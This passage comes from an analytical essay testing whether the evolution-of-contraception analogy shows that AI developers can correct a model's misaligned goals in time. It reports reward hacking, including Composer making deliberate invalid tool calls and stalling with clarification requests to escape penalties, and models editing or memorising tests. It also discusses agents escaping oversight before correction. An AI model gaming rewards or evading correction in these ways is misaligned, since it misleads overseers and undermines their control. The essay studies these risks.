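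The clearest cases of rescue are bacteria, viruses and cancers that evolve resistance to drugs, often after an initial decline that looks like a cure. They have huge populations and short generations. Doctors have had more success against HIV and tuberculosis by giving several drugs at once, because a virus or bacterium that resists only one drug is still vulnerable to the others. A population that could adapt to any one of several changes may not survive all of them at once, which gives some support, at least in biology, to Yudkowsky's worry about many safeguards failing together.

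It is hard to tell whether evolution has rescued a wild population, because biologists have to show both that the population evolved and that it would otherwise have died out. Tasmanian devils are evolving resistance to a contagious facial cancer, but diseases don't always wipe out hosts that fail to evolve. Similarly, the black snakes adapted to toads, and reports from the time describe steep declines, but nobody knows whether the snakes would otherwise have disappeared.

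One of the best recent cases is the scarlet monkeyflower, a wildflower of the western United States. In *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*, Anstett, Anstett and colleagues (2026) tracked its genes and population sizes through an exceptional drought. Several populations rebounded while others did not, and rapid evolution predicted recovery.

In *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, Holt and Gomulkiewicz conclude from theory that evolution "would rarely save species from extinction" if a severe change hit a whole species at once. Their reason is that the populations under the strongest selection are also the closest to dying out.

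All of this assumes that the new environment stays constant. When Barfield and Holt simulated a best trait value that kept changing, populations kept dying out throughout the simulation, in some cases 10,000 generations later. Some had kept up with the change for a long time before they collapsed.

So selection often repairs a misleading cue, but not reliably enough to support a general rule about outer optimizers. Whether a particular population will adapt depends on its size, its genetic variation and how long the new conditions last.

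### Failures that leave no trace

Any count of successes and failures would also be misleading, because extinct populations are harder to study. Phillips and Shine could collect snakes only where snakes still lived, so none of the twelve could have come from a valley where black snakes had died out. Geneticists who look for signs of past rescue in living genomes have the same problem, since populations that died out left no living genomes to sequence. Some failures are never recorded. Conservation biologists in Europe have long suspected that many butterfly populations there died out in the same way as the one at Schneider's Meadow, but those butterflies had become dependent on farming before anyone was studying them.

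There is also a bias in the other direction, because conservation biologists study species in trouble. If a large population loses a few percent of its young to a trap that disappears within ten generations, the trap may never attract anyone's attention. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

The same problem affects Cannell's point, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, that nobody has found the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing. He concedes in passing that we would not be here to ask if such failures were too common, but replies that we could still have lived among the remains of species that failed before us.

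A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose that technological species arise on a planet one after another, that each has a probability *f* of dying out, and that this goes on until one of them lasts. The lasting species will find the remains of

$$\frac{f}{1-f}$$

earlier ones, on average. If *f* is 0.9, that is nine, so finding none would be good evidence that failure is less common than that. But now suppose that a planet produces at most one technological species in its lifetime. Nine out of ten such planets end up with ruins and nobody to look at them. On the tenth, the survivors find no ruins, just as they would if *f* were close to zero. As far as anyone knows, Earth has produced one such species in over four billion years, so the second picture is at least as plausible as the first, and the missing ruins tell us very little.

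It is also too early to say that humans have passed Cannell's test. He notes that people have had versions of the condom for at least 5,000 years and herbal contraceptives for perhaps much longer. But family sizes stayed large in most of the world until the last two centuries, so these older methods can't have separated sex from reproduction nearly as much as modern contraception has. The test also counts only extinction as failure, and a species might stop serving its genes in some other way while its members flourished.

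### Which conditions humans meet

Humans meet some of the conditions for rescue better than almost any other large animal. The population exceeds eight billion. Family size is partly heritable, and people already differ in how much they want children, so selection could act without new mutations. The maximum growth rate is also high, since most couples could raise more than five children if they wanted to.

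Humans also have a long time before their population becomes dangerously small. If women everywhere had 1.5 children each, against a replacement level of 2.1, the population would shrink to about 71% of its size in each generation. It would fall from eight billion to ten million in about twenty generations, or 560 years, and ten million is far above any critical size that biologists worry about. The population with low heritability in the table above was in danger after six generations.

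None of this guarantees that selection will repair human desires. The human population could recover without any change in what people want, just as smaller heads help snakes survive without changing their appetite.

The ecologist Nordstrom observes in University of Colorado Boulder's *Can evolutionary rescue help even long lived species going extinct* (2026) that the species at greatest risk of extinction tend to be longer lived. In Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model, a long generation slows a population's decline as much as it slows adaptation, so it doesn't affect whether the population adapts in time, provided that the environment changes once and then stays constant. If the environment keeps changing, a long generation is a serious disadvantage. The snakes and the butterflies each took around 23 generations to adapt. Humans would need more than 600 years to go through that many generations,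 while the pill, in vitro fertilisation and the contraceptive implant all arrived within about 30 years.

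## Whether slow correction can keep up with fast learners

Natural selection takes one step per generation, or one every twenty to thirty years for humans. Between steps, people learn, invent things and rebuild the places they live in. One objection to the correction argument is that selection is too slow. An outer optimizer can repair a proxy goal only if its steps come faster than changes in the agents' behaviour and surroundings, because otherwise each repair suits conditions that have already passed.

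In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that contraception and other advanced technology arrived "in one very fast burst" compared with the speed of selection. He describes the rise of human intelligence as a takeoff of some 50,000 years, with farming beginning about 40,000 years in. At 28 years a generation, the takeoff lasted roughly 1,800 generations, and the contraceptive pill has existed for little more than the last two.

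The ancient condoms that Cannell mentions don't change this much. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* itself suggests that cultural evolution would have worked against their wide use, which would have left selection little to act on.

### Chasing a moving target

In the model of evolutionary rescue from the previous section, the environment changes once and then stays put. Each generation, a fraction k of the gap between the population's average trait and the best one remains. Now suppose that the best value also moves further away by δ every generation. The gap no longer closes, but settles at a constant size d*:

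$$d_{t+1} = k\,d_t + \delta \qquad\qquad d^* = \frac{\delta}{1-k}$$

With a heritability of 0.5, k was 0.9, so the population lagged its environment by ten generations' worth of change. With a heritability of 0.1, k was 0.98 and the lag was fifty generations' worth. The hypothetical animals in that example could maintain their numbers only while the lag was below about 2 standard deviations, so the first population could cope with an environment that moved 0.2 standard deviations per generation, and the second with only 0.04.

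The population trails by a fixed number of steps, so the delay depends on how long each step takes. Even the faster population, if it were human, would have drives ten generations, or about 280 years, out of date. An outer optimizer that took one step an hour and corrected the same fraction each time would be ten hours behind.

Tekofsky predicted selection for the desire for children in a comment on So8res's post, but she wrote there that catching up would take "a few generations of constant environment", and that this was not going to happen at the current rate of technological progress. By her account, then, the "retraining" of humans may never finish. In the earlier example, the desire for children took about 13 generations to rise by one standard deviation, and reproductive technology is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long.

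Her condition is stricter than necessary, though. Selection can make steady progress in a changing world if the changes keep favouring the same trait. A woman who badly wants children will probably have more of them than her neighbours whether condoms, pills or implants are available, so these inventions may all select for wanting children. Progress would stop or reverse if an invention changed the direction of selection, as the end of grazing did for the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow.

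### How much a person learns in one generation

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts a rough number on how much people learn between one step of selection and the next. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

$$2 \times 20 \times 31.6\ \text{million} \approx 1.26\ \text{billion}$$

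which he gives as about 1.2 billion inner updates for every outer step. In most animals, nearly all of this learning vanishes when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If one part in 10,000 survives, each generation adds about 126,000 updates' worth of knowledge to the common stock, and Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

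The multiplication is right, but the inputs are guesses. Some of them make little difference, since leaving out eight hours of sleep a night cuts the total by a third and a generation of 28 years raises it by 40%. The result depends much more on the assumption that one brain update accumulates as much information as one generation of selection (Pope thinks it probably accumulates more). If a generation of selection accumulated as much as a thousand brain updates, culture would be only about 126 times as fast. That would still support the timescale objection, because people could transform their surroundings many times over before selection caught up.

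The updates in Pope's calculation also don't push people towards having more children. Brains learn from rewards they produce themselves, such as pleasure and relief from pain, so each of the billion updates is an opportunity to get better at satisfying the drives a person already has.

Pope nevertheless finds the calculation reassuring about AI. He uses it to argue that human abilities rose so suddenly because culture gave people a vastly faster way of accumulating knowledge, which selection had left almost unused. AI developers have left no similar gap, he argues, because they already put most of their computing power into a single large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method gave the inner loop 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, but later researchers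 got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner loop. To repeat what happened with humans, a developer would have to give the inner learner billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, and then leave it unsupervised.

### What counts as a generation for an AI

How reassuring this is depends on which AI process corresponds to a generation, and people who compare evolution with AI disagree about that. *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"* (2024), by the pseudonymous Noosphere89, responds to entries on Yudkowsky's list, and a dispute about timescales followed in the comments.

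One commenter compared evolution to the whole field of AI research, and a human lifetime to a training run. If a person's fitness is roughly their number of grandchildren, one round of selection takes about fifty years. The biggest training runs take months. Fifty years is 120 times as long as five months, but the commenter doubted that this mattered much, because an AI may do more thinking in five months than a person does in fifty years. To match the person, the AI would have to think 120 times as fast, or 80 times as fast if the person sleeps eight hours a night and the AI runs continuously.

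The reply was that fifty years is far too short. Contraception and the other usual examples of misalignment took 10,000 to 300,000 years to appear, and mammals generally need thousands of years of selection to develop a noticeable new trait. On these figures evolution is slower by four or five orders of magnitude, or more. (Ten thousand years is 24,000 times as long as five months.)

The two sides were measuring different things. Fifty years is how long it takes to determine one person's reproductive success, while thousands of years is how long selection takes to change a species. The AI equivalent of the second figure would be the time developers need to remove an unwanted tendency, which might be several years because it might take several models. The reply made an exception for extreme selection, and some of the animals in the previous section fall under it. Black snakes, for example,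 adapted to cane toads in about 70 years at most. The first commenter wanted someone to model the difference and then measure it, which seems right.

The commenter also pointed out that people care whether an AI puts humanity on a path to a disaster that takes a century to play out, but no training run can last long enough to test for this. The commenter thought good behaviour over a year, or even a month, would probably be enough in practice. That is plausible for a model that gives bad advice, but less so for one whose mistakes build up slowly.

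The outer step could be a whole training run or a single update to the weights by gradient descent within that run. A 90-day run with a million updates would make one about every eight seconds. Some corrections, such as a different mix of training data, may require developers to start a new run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that training times for the leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms, and that the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027.

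Developers also correct models by releasing new ones. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the software company Cursor released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 and later improved on it with Composer 2.5. A released model can do a lot of work before its successor arrives. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Google launched the model on 18 November and it reached this total by 4 December. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and API tokens are those that pass through the interface other companies' software uses.

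Developers can also correct a model in two ways while it is in use. They can patch it, for instance by changing its standing instructions or adding a filter, or they can keep training it, as Cursor does. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can produce a new version about every five hours.

| Outer step | Time between steps | What happens in between |
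| --- | --- | --- |
| Human generation | 20 years, in Pope's calculation | About 1.3 billion brain updates per person |
| Weight update | About 8 seconds in the example above | The model processes one batch of training data, often millions of tokens |
| Continual training of Composer | About 5 hours | Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the model |
| Training run | Weeks to about 9 months | Earlier models stay in use |
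| New release | Often months | Gemini 4 Neon handled 100 trillion API tokens in 16 days |
| Patch | As long as people take to notice the fault and fix it | At Neon's average rate, about 6 trillion API tokens a day |

### Seconds during training

On the figures in the table, a model in training gets about 80 million weight updates in one human generation. The comparison is crude, because a single weight update usually changes a model very little. But an update could be millions of times less effective than a generation of selection, and gradient descent would still correct faster.

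Gradient descent also gets more detailed feedback than natural selection does. When a language model learns to predict text, every token it predicts gets a score. Under selection, the thousands of decisions a person makes over a lifetime share a single result, which is how many copies of their genes survive. Noosphere89 similarly describes developers' goals as much more densely defined than evolution's. The advantage shrinks in reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and then receives a reward. An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a programming task and get a single score at the end.

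So the timescale objection is weak when a proxy goal fails during training. If the maze agent meets blue doors in training, it loses reward immediately, and its weights begin to change within seconds.

### Months after release

Once developers release a model, its weights usually stay fixed. It can learn within a conversation, and some agents keep notes, but nothing corrects the underlying goals until someone patches, retrains or replaces the model. If a flaw in those goals first shows up while a customer is using the model, the relevant interval runs from that failure to the next correction.

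A model can process a great deal of text in that interval. Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion tokens in 16 days, about 80,000 times the number of brain updates that Pope attributes to one person over 20 years. But tokens are not updates, and this total includes text that customers sent as well as text the model wrote. The tokens were also spread over a huge number of separate conversations, most of which could not build on one another. Many of these conversations would be better compared to the work of a very large workforce whose members all have the same habits and never meet.

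The volume is also growing. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that API traffic to Google's models rose by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that pace, traffic doubles about every six months, so if a company takes as long to fix a fault as it did six months earlier, its models will handle about twice as much traffic before the fix.

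If the worry is an agent that pursues its own goal, the length of the tasks it can complete matters more than the volume of work, because a plan needs many steps in a row. Globaia, using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports that by April 2026 the best agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In 2019 the equivalent was two seconds. The length is doubling every 129 days, so if a company releases a new model every six months, each can handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as the last.

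Defenders of the correction argument can reply that this is manageable, because developers only have to correct whatever goes wrong between one release and the next. Pope lists eight methods of aligning models and eleven advances in AI ability, and expects no advance to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. If he is right, developers can expect earlier corrections to last. But his advances are things like better use of training data and software that gets more out of existing chips, which make a model stronger without necessarily putting it in a position to do something new and drastic.

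Danger may also grow less steadily than capability. Each model in a series could be slightly more capable than the last and cause only minor trouble, until one is capable enough to do serious damage. Developers might have learned nothing from the earlier releases about what to correct.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns that model. In MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He objects that "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the results carry over to dangerous ones. The ratio of inner to outer steps hardly matters in such a case, because even weight updates every eight seconds would not help if the first failure that revealed the wrong goal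 also killed the people running the training.

How much weight this warning deserves depends on how many failures can't be corrected in time. The flattery and careless coding that developers deal with now leave plenty of time for a second attempt, and fast correction is worth having for all such failures. A single exception would be enough to justify the warning, but it would take an agent that could do something irreversible before anyone stepped in, or prevent people from stepping in.

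### Training that continues after release

Cursor's continual training falls between these two cases. Jackson and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of Composer and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests to check that the new version is no worse, and releases it. In a comparison with an earlier version, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

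Unlike most models, Composer therefore learns in the conditions where people use it. Jackson and colleagues adopted their method partly because they found users hard to simulate. When users change their behavior or start using new tools, the change enters the training data within hours. By the formula above, a model corrected this often should lag only slightly behind changes in its environment.

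Speed didn't stop Composer from learning the wrong thing, however. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any example in which Composer had made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

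In another case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff hadn't noticed and changed the reward. In both cases the outer optimizer was working quickly and as designed, and its frequent updates taught the model the trick. People had to spot the problem, understand it and rewrite the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long that took, but it matters more than the length of the five-hour update cycle, because every cycle before the fix could make the behaviour stronger.

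Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use, because real users complain, whereas a simulated test records a higher score. That should hold for faults that users can see. Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work on longer tasks in the background and come back to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer, though clearer, because users will be judging finished work. As agents become able to do more on their own, they will do more work before anyone corrects their mistakes.

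Some faults take much longer than that to discover. If Composer wrote code with a security hole that nobody found for a year, Cursor could run about 1,750 training cycles in the meantime. The user would probably have been satisfied with the code, so the first of those cycles might have rewarded the model for writing it.

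## Mismatches that the agent's own intelligence creates

Contraception, sweeteners and pornography are a distribution shift that humans created themselves. People already wanted sex and sweetness, and they made these things while looking for easier ways to get them. Cane toads were also a distribution shift for the Australian snakes they poisoned, but the snakes had no part in bringing them to Australia, and the toads were not a response to anything the snakes wanted.

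AI systems face many imposed shifts. For example, a program trained to predict car crashes from summer data will eventually encounter snowy roads (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*). *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how the requests people send to chatbots also drift after release. Some of that drift may come from users learning what the chatbot can do, though.

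Women choose the pill knowing what it does, and companies develop new contraceptives because people will buy them, although hardly any user helped to invent the pill and for each one it is part of the world she grew up in. A search for easier ways to satisfy a drive is much more likely than a cold winter or a new predator to break the link between that drive and reproduction, because most of the effort of reproducing goes into raising children. dynomight attributes much of the gap between human behaviour and fitness to intelligence, arguing that planning makes people far better at "reward hacking", or getting a reward without doing what it originally encouraged.

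### One drive, two rounds

Suppose selection responds to contraception by making people enjoy caring for infants. People who love it have more babies, and their children inherit some of that love. After many generations, births recover because selection has changed people's drives to suit a world with contraception.

Then a company starts selling a robot infant that is warm, smells like a baby and learns to recognise its owner. Unlike a real infant, it sleeps through the night, and its owner can switch it off to go on holiday. It sells best to the people whom selection has just shaped to love infant care.

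Some invented numbers show what selection can do next. Let D be how well an option satisfies the drive, c its cost to the person, and s the strength of the drive. The person picks whichever option has the higher value of sD − c. A real baby has D = 10 and c = 8, and the robot has D = 6 and c = 1. When s is 1, the baby is worth 2 and the robot 5, so the person buys the robot. If selection doubles the strength of the drive, the baby is worth 12 and the robot 11, and the person has the baby. In general, the person chooses the baby when

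$$s > \frac{c_{\text{baby}} - c_{\text{robot}}}{D_{\text{baby}} - D_{\text{robot}}}$$

For this robot the threshold is 7/4, or 1.75. If the company improves the robot until D is 9, the threshold rises to 7. If the robot becomes as satisfying as a baby, no drive is strong enough, because a stronger drive makes both options more attractive by the same amount.

Selection would then have to change what people respond to. It might favour people who get bored with a robot infant that never grows up, but the company could then build one that grows up. Engineers can make each improvement in a few years, while selection takes many generations to counter it.

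The sequence could end, though. Some people might want a child that is real, rather than one that smells and feels right. They would refuse even a perfect robot unless someone deceived them about what it was. So whether the sequence ends depends on whether selection can produce drives aimed at the child itself, or only drives that respond to signs of a child.

### Falling birth rates before the pill

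Birth rates in France began to fall long before good contraceptives arrived, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence created the gap by inventing them. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) uses millions of online family-tree records to date the start of the decline to about 1760, more than a century before other countries. France was then poor and rural, its literacy rate was half of England's, and about half of French children died before the age of five. Condoms existed, but they were made of linen or animal intestines, and few people could afford them.

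Couples seem to have relied mainly on withdrawal, which appears in the Bible and was well known long before the decline. In 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man" had reached the countryside.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a broader version of this point in a 2013 post for Econlib. He argues that sex without reproduction became possible as soon as "cavemen" worked out where babies come from. He adds that the US government issued condoms to a generation of soldiers in the Second World War, who then came home and started the baby boom. In an earlier Econlib post, he disputes the idea that people evolved to want sex but not descendants, citing God's promise in Genesis to multiply Abraham's seed "as the stars of the heaven".

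One of Caplan's readers objected that people have sex so often that unreliable methods will frequently fail. That is a fair reason to think the pill made a difference, but French couples considerably reduced the size of their families with methods that often fail. Caplan's biblical quotations are weaker evidence. A promise of countless descendants may have appealed to the leaders of a small tribe surrounded by enemies, but we can infer little from it about how many children an ordinary mother wanted.

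### What changed in France and Britain

Blanc attributes the decline in French fertility to the Catholic Church losing its hold on people. He measures this by how many priests in each area refused to swear loyalty to the revolutionary state in 1791, since refusals were more common where religion stayed strong. Families in those places were larger than elsewhere after 1760, but not before. Among people born in the same district, those whose parents came from more religious districts had more children, which suggests that families kept their norms about family size when they moved.

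Changes in inheritance law also affected fertility. In parts of France, parents could leave the whole farm to one heir until reforms in 1793 required them to divide it equally. In *Revolutionary Transition*, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2023) compared women who were still young enough to have children in 1793 with women who were already too old, both in places where the reforms changed the rules and in places where they did not. They estimate that a woman who spent all her fertile years under the new rules had about 0.7 fewer children. This was a fall of about a quarter from the previous average of 2.92 surviving children in the affected places, and it involved no new contraceptive.

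The turning point in Britain came in 1877, when the activists Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant were tried for publishing a book that defended people's right to choose the size of their families. They had hoped to be arrested, and newspapers reported the case widely. Birth rates in England and Wales began to fall sharply that year in every region, in both towns and countryside. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) found the same shift among English-speaking Canadians but not among their French-speaking neighbours, who lived under the same laws and in the same economy. The book contained some basic advice on contraception, so the trial may have spread knowledge as well as changing attitudes, but most researchers think the available methods changed little in this period.

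Small families also spread along language lines. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, describe a comparison of 70 French-speaking villages in Belgium, each paired with a nearby Dutch-speaking village in similar economic conditions. In 62 of the pairs, fertility fell first in the French-speaking village, on average about twenty years earlier. Melki, Rapoport and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility*, found that when more people migrated from a European region to France, fertility in that region was lower a few decades later.

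Money may still have mattered. Spolaore and Wacziarg think people needed both reasons to want fewer children and norms that let them act on those reasons. But Overcoming Bias' *French Fertility Fall* points out that England was richer and more urban than France, yet its fertility started to fall a century later.

### Status as the proxy that failed

Historical evidence suggests that the desire for wealth or status may be another proxy that stopped leading to more children. Most accounts of the AI analogy focus instead on the desire for sex, which contraception separated from reproduction. In many small-scale societies, people with more wealth or status have more children, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, while in market economies researchers often find no link or a negative one. Cummins reports in *Why did fertility decline*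 that wealthier people in England and France had more children before the decline and fewer once it began, and that the richest limited their families first. The rich could best afford children, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why they were the first to have fewer.

A desire for status would have helped people reproduce as long as status brought more surviving children. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports that some researchers have suggested this inherited link between status and reproduction helped to drive the fall in birth rates, because parents invested more and more in each child's prospects. A French farmer who stopped at two children to keep his land undivided was planning carefully for his family's standing rather than for the number of his descendants.

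He might have been right about his descendants too, if small families did better over several generations. Colleran (2016) reviewed the research in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and found no evidence that they do. She also notes that many evolutionary psychologists explain low fertility as a mismatch between old drives and modern contraception, but have done almost no theoretical work to develop the idea. AI researchers have therefore relied heavily on an example with little theory behind it.

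Education probably strengthened the pull of status later on. Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, analysed data from 237 countries and territories for the years 1800 to 2020. Let λ be the birth rate and e₀ life expectancy. Before about 1950, most countries whose birth rates were falling followed one pattern, and since then most have followed another:

$$\lambda e_0 \approx \text{constant} \qquad\qquad \lambda\, e^{\,e_0/17} \approx \text{constant}$$

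A rise in life expectancy from 60 to 70 goes with a 14% fall in the birth rate under the older pattern and a fall of about 44% under the newer one. Itao explains the difference with a model in which parents try to maximise their children's total economic output, and so start to have fewer children and give each more schooling. The date of the change is approximate because records for many countries begin only in 1950.

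### How much is left for intelligence to explain

The demographer Ansley Coale proposed that couples limit how many children they have only when they see the number as a choice, have a reason to want fewer, and know how to prevent births. No animal without foresight could meet these conditions, so intelligence was necessary for this mismatch between behavior and reproductive fitness.

Intelligence does much less to explain when the gap opened. Fertility began to fall among French peasants in 1760 and among the British in 1877, but neither group had become more intelligent. The changes were in what their neighbours approved of, what the law did with their land, and what a child needed to get on in life. Modern contraception later made small families easier to achieve, and probably smaller than they would otherwise have been, but it cannot have started a decline that was already two centuries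 old.

But births fell quickly in both countries once the old norms weakened, which suggests that many couples already wanted fewer children and that religion or social pressure had been holding them back. On this view, culture had been hiding a mismatch between human drives and reproduction, and people used their intelligence to exploit it as soon as culture allowed. I find this plausible for Britain, where the fall was so abrupt, but it makes the human example more complicated than a clever agent finding a loophole. People also lowered births unintentionally, by building schools and labour markets for reasons unrelated to family size.

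### Substitutes that people refuse

People do not accept every substitute. A reader of dynomight's essay observes that most people would happily eat sweets with no calories, but find the idea of AI friends or an artificial child horrifying. Taking a pill to avoid conceiving is socially acceptable, but taking one to feel the emotions of parenthood without a child "sounds deeply wrong". The reader contrasts this with birds that neglect their own eggs to sit on huge fake ones. In the reader's view, humans found ways to cheat their drives too quickly for evolution to block them one by one, so a general resistance to cheating evolved.

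If so, a robot infant would sell badly and the sequence of repairs might stop early. But the evolutionary story is a guess, and people's horror at a product that hardly anyone has tried is weak evidence of how they will act once it is good and their friends own one. Respectable Victorians were appalled by contraception until shortly before they started using it. dynomight also suspects that television and other substitutes have already weakened people's interest in making friends.

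The resistance seems strongest when people care about a particular person. A mother who wants her son to recover from an illness would not accept a drug that made her believe he had recovered, because her wish is about him and a pleasant feeling would not fulfil it.

Culture also keeps many people having children, because parents who value family life tend to raise children who value it too. But dynomight does not find this reassuring about AI. If AI systems passed ideas to one another, the ideas that spread best might be ones such as copying themselves to more servers, whatever their developers wanted. The French and British cases partly support this worry, because the taste for small families spread through the same channels that carry a wish for large ones.

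### Ice cream

Quintin Pope argues that developers have an advantage that natural selection lacked. Selection gave people brains that reward them for eating sugar, fat and salt. Ice cream did not exist while those brains evolved, so selection could not penalise a liking for it. When people today eat ice cream, the reward makes them want it again. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for doing bad things. He grants that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward models without knowing exactly how they work, but he thinks it requires no fundamentally new method.

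This is a good answer when developers can anticipate the new option. They can put a tempting shortcut in front of a model during training and penalise the model for taking it, whereas evolution couldn't penalise early humans for eating ice cream because they never encountered any. The answer is weaker for options that the AI itself will invent, because developers can't train on those until they or the AI have thought of them. A capable planner may also want an option before trying it, just as someone who loves sugar and cream can guess from a recipe that they would like ice cream.

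### Learners that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues described this problem early on in machine learning. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Such changes aren't always bad. For example, a good collision alarm gets drivers to brake, which prevents the collision it predicted.

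One of their experiments is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers wanted the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, which means defecting. With ordinary training, it almost always defected. They then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

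Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated news service, where users grew more interested in whatever topics they were shown. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. To counter this, they moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from any change. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most of the simple games but did not work well in the news service.

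The simulation was built so that some drift would occur, and it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in real products. It does show that an outer optimizer can favour a shift that the agent itself causes, because the recommender scored higher by influencing its users. Contraception, by contrast, lowers people's reproductive success.

Cursor's commercial coding model, Composer, has since changed which of its failures entered the training data by deliberately making invalid tool calls. Some researchers now give models influence over their training data on purpose. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and writes lists of implications, rewordings or questions and answers, which then serve as training documents.

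### When closing loopholes is enough

Developers who find a loophole can train the model not to use it, and then look for the next one. Suppose a model has 100 loopholes available and each round of training closes half of those that remain. If no new ones appear, fewer than one is left after seven rounds. More generally, if L is the number of loopholes, r the share that each round closes and g the number of new ones that appear,

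$$L_{t+1} = (1-r)L_t + g \qquad\qquad L^* = \frac{g}{r}$$

With 20 new loopholes per round, the number of loopholes settles at 40 instead of falling to zero. If each model is more capable than the last and g grows by half every round, that number eventually grows by half every round too.

So training on newly found loopholes should converge when the model's abilities and surroundings stay roughly fixed and developers can recognise a loophole once they see it. Board games and narrow office tasks are examples of roughly fixed settings. Training converges faster if each correction generalises, so that a model penalised for faking one test result stops faking others. Whether corrections do generalise needs to be tested by experiment.

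Training merely moves the problem if each correction leaves the model pursuing a new sign of success that it can produce more easily as its abilities grow. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests. If developers lock the test files, it may learn to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. Hidden tests would stop that, but a more able model might work out what they are likely to contain. The developers would make lasting progress only if the model's goal became writing programs that work.

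## Agents that leave the process correcting them

Closing loopholes and selecting for fertility both take many rounds, and the agent has to remain subject to correction throughout. Selection can strengthen a drive only while people keep having children who inherit their differences, and developers can retrain a model only while they still control it. The irreversibility objection is that an intelligent agent may escape its outer optimizer before the correction is complete, and will then keep whatever goals it has.

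Leaving selection is a different problem from adapting too slowly. If the world stopped changing, a population that had fallen behind would eventually catch up, but people who no longer reproduced through genes never would. Leaving also differs from going extinct while adapting, because the people who leave may be doing very well by their own standards.

### Routes out of genetic selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can test several embryos and choose one. Natural selection carries on, since some couples still have more children than others, but the parents' choice adds a second kind of selection that can act much faster. Suppose a genetic score explains 10% of the variation in how much people want children, and a couple choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above that couple's mean, and one couple's embryos vary about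 1/√2 times as much as people in general, so the expected gain is

$$1.54 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.34$$

standard deviations in one generation. In the earlier example, natural selection raised the desire for children by only 0.075.

But few parents would choose on that basis. They are more likely to select against disease, or for height or intelligence, so any change in the desire for children would be a side effect. In Iceland, people with genetic variants associated with more schooling had slightly fewer children, so parents who selected for those variants would be reversing the effect of natural selection. Embryo selection speeds up genetic change but directs it towards the traits parents want for their children.

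Gene editing would redirect selection at first and might eventually end it. In *Eugenics and Evolution*, Friedman argues that evolution would still control the population's genes under every policy he compares, including one that leaves genetic choices to parents. But he thinks sufficiently advanced genetic engineering might break the link between a gene's reproductive success and how common it becomes. If engineers designed every child's genome from scratch, for example, a trait could vanish even though the people who had it left many descendants.

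Much longer lives could slow selection down or strengthen it. If people lived to 300 but still had their children at around 28, generations would follow one another as quickly as they do now. If they postponed children until 84, the 13 generations in the earlier example would take about 1,100 years instead of 370. But a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that longer lives would let people who love having children have more of them. Someone who stayed fertile for two centuries and had a child every ten years would have 20 children.

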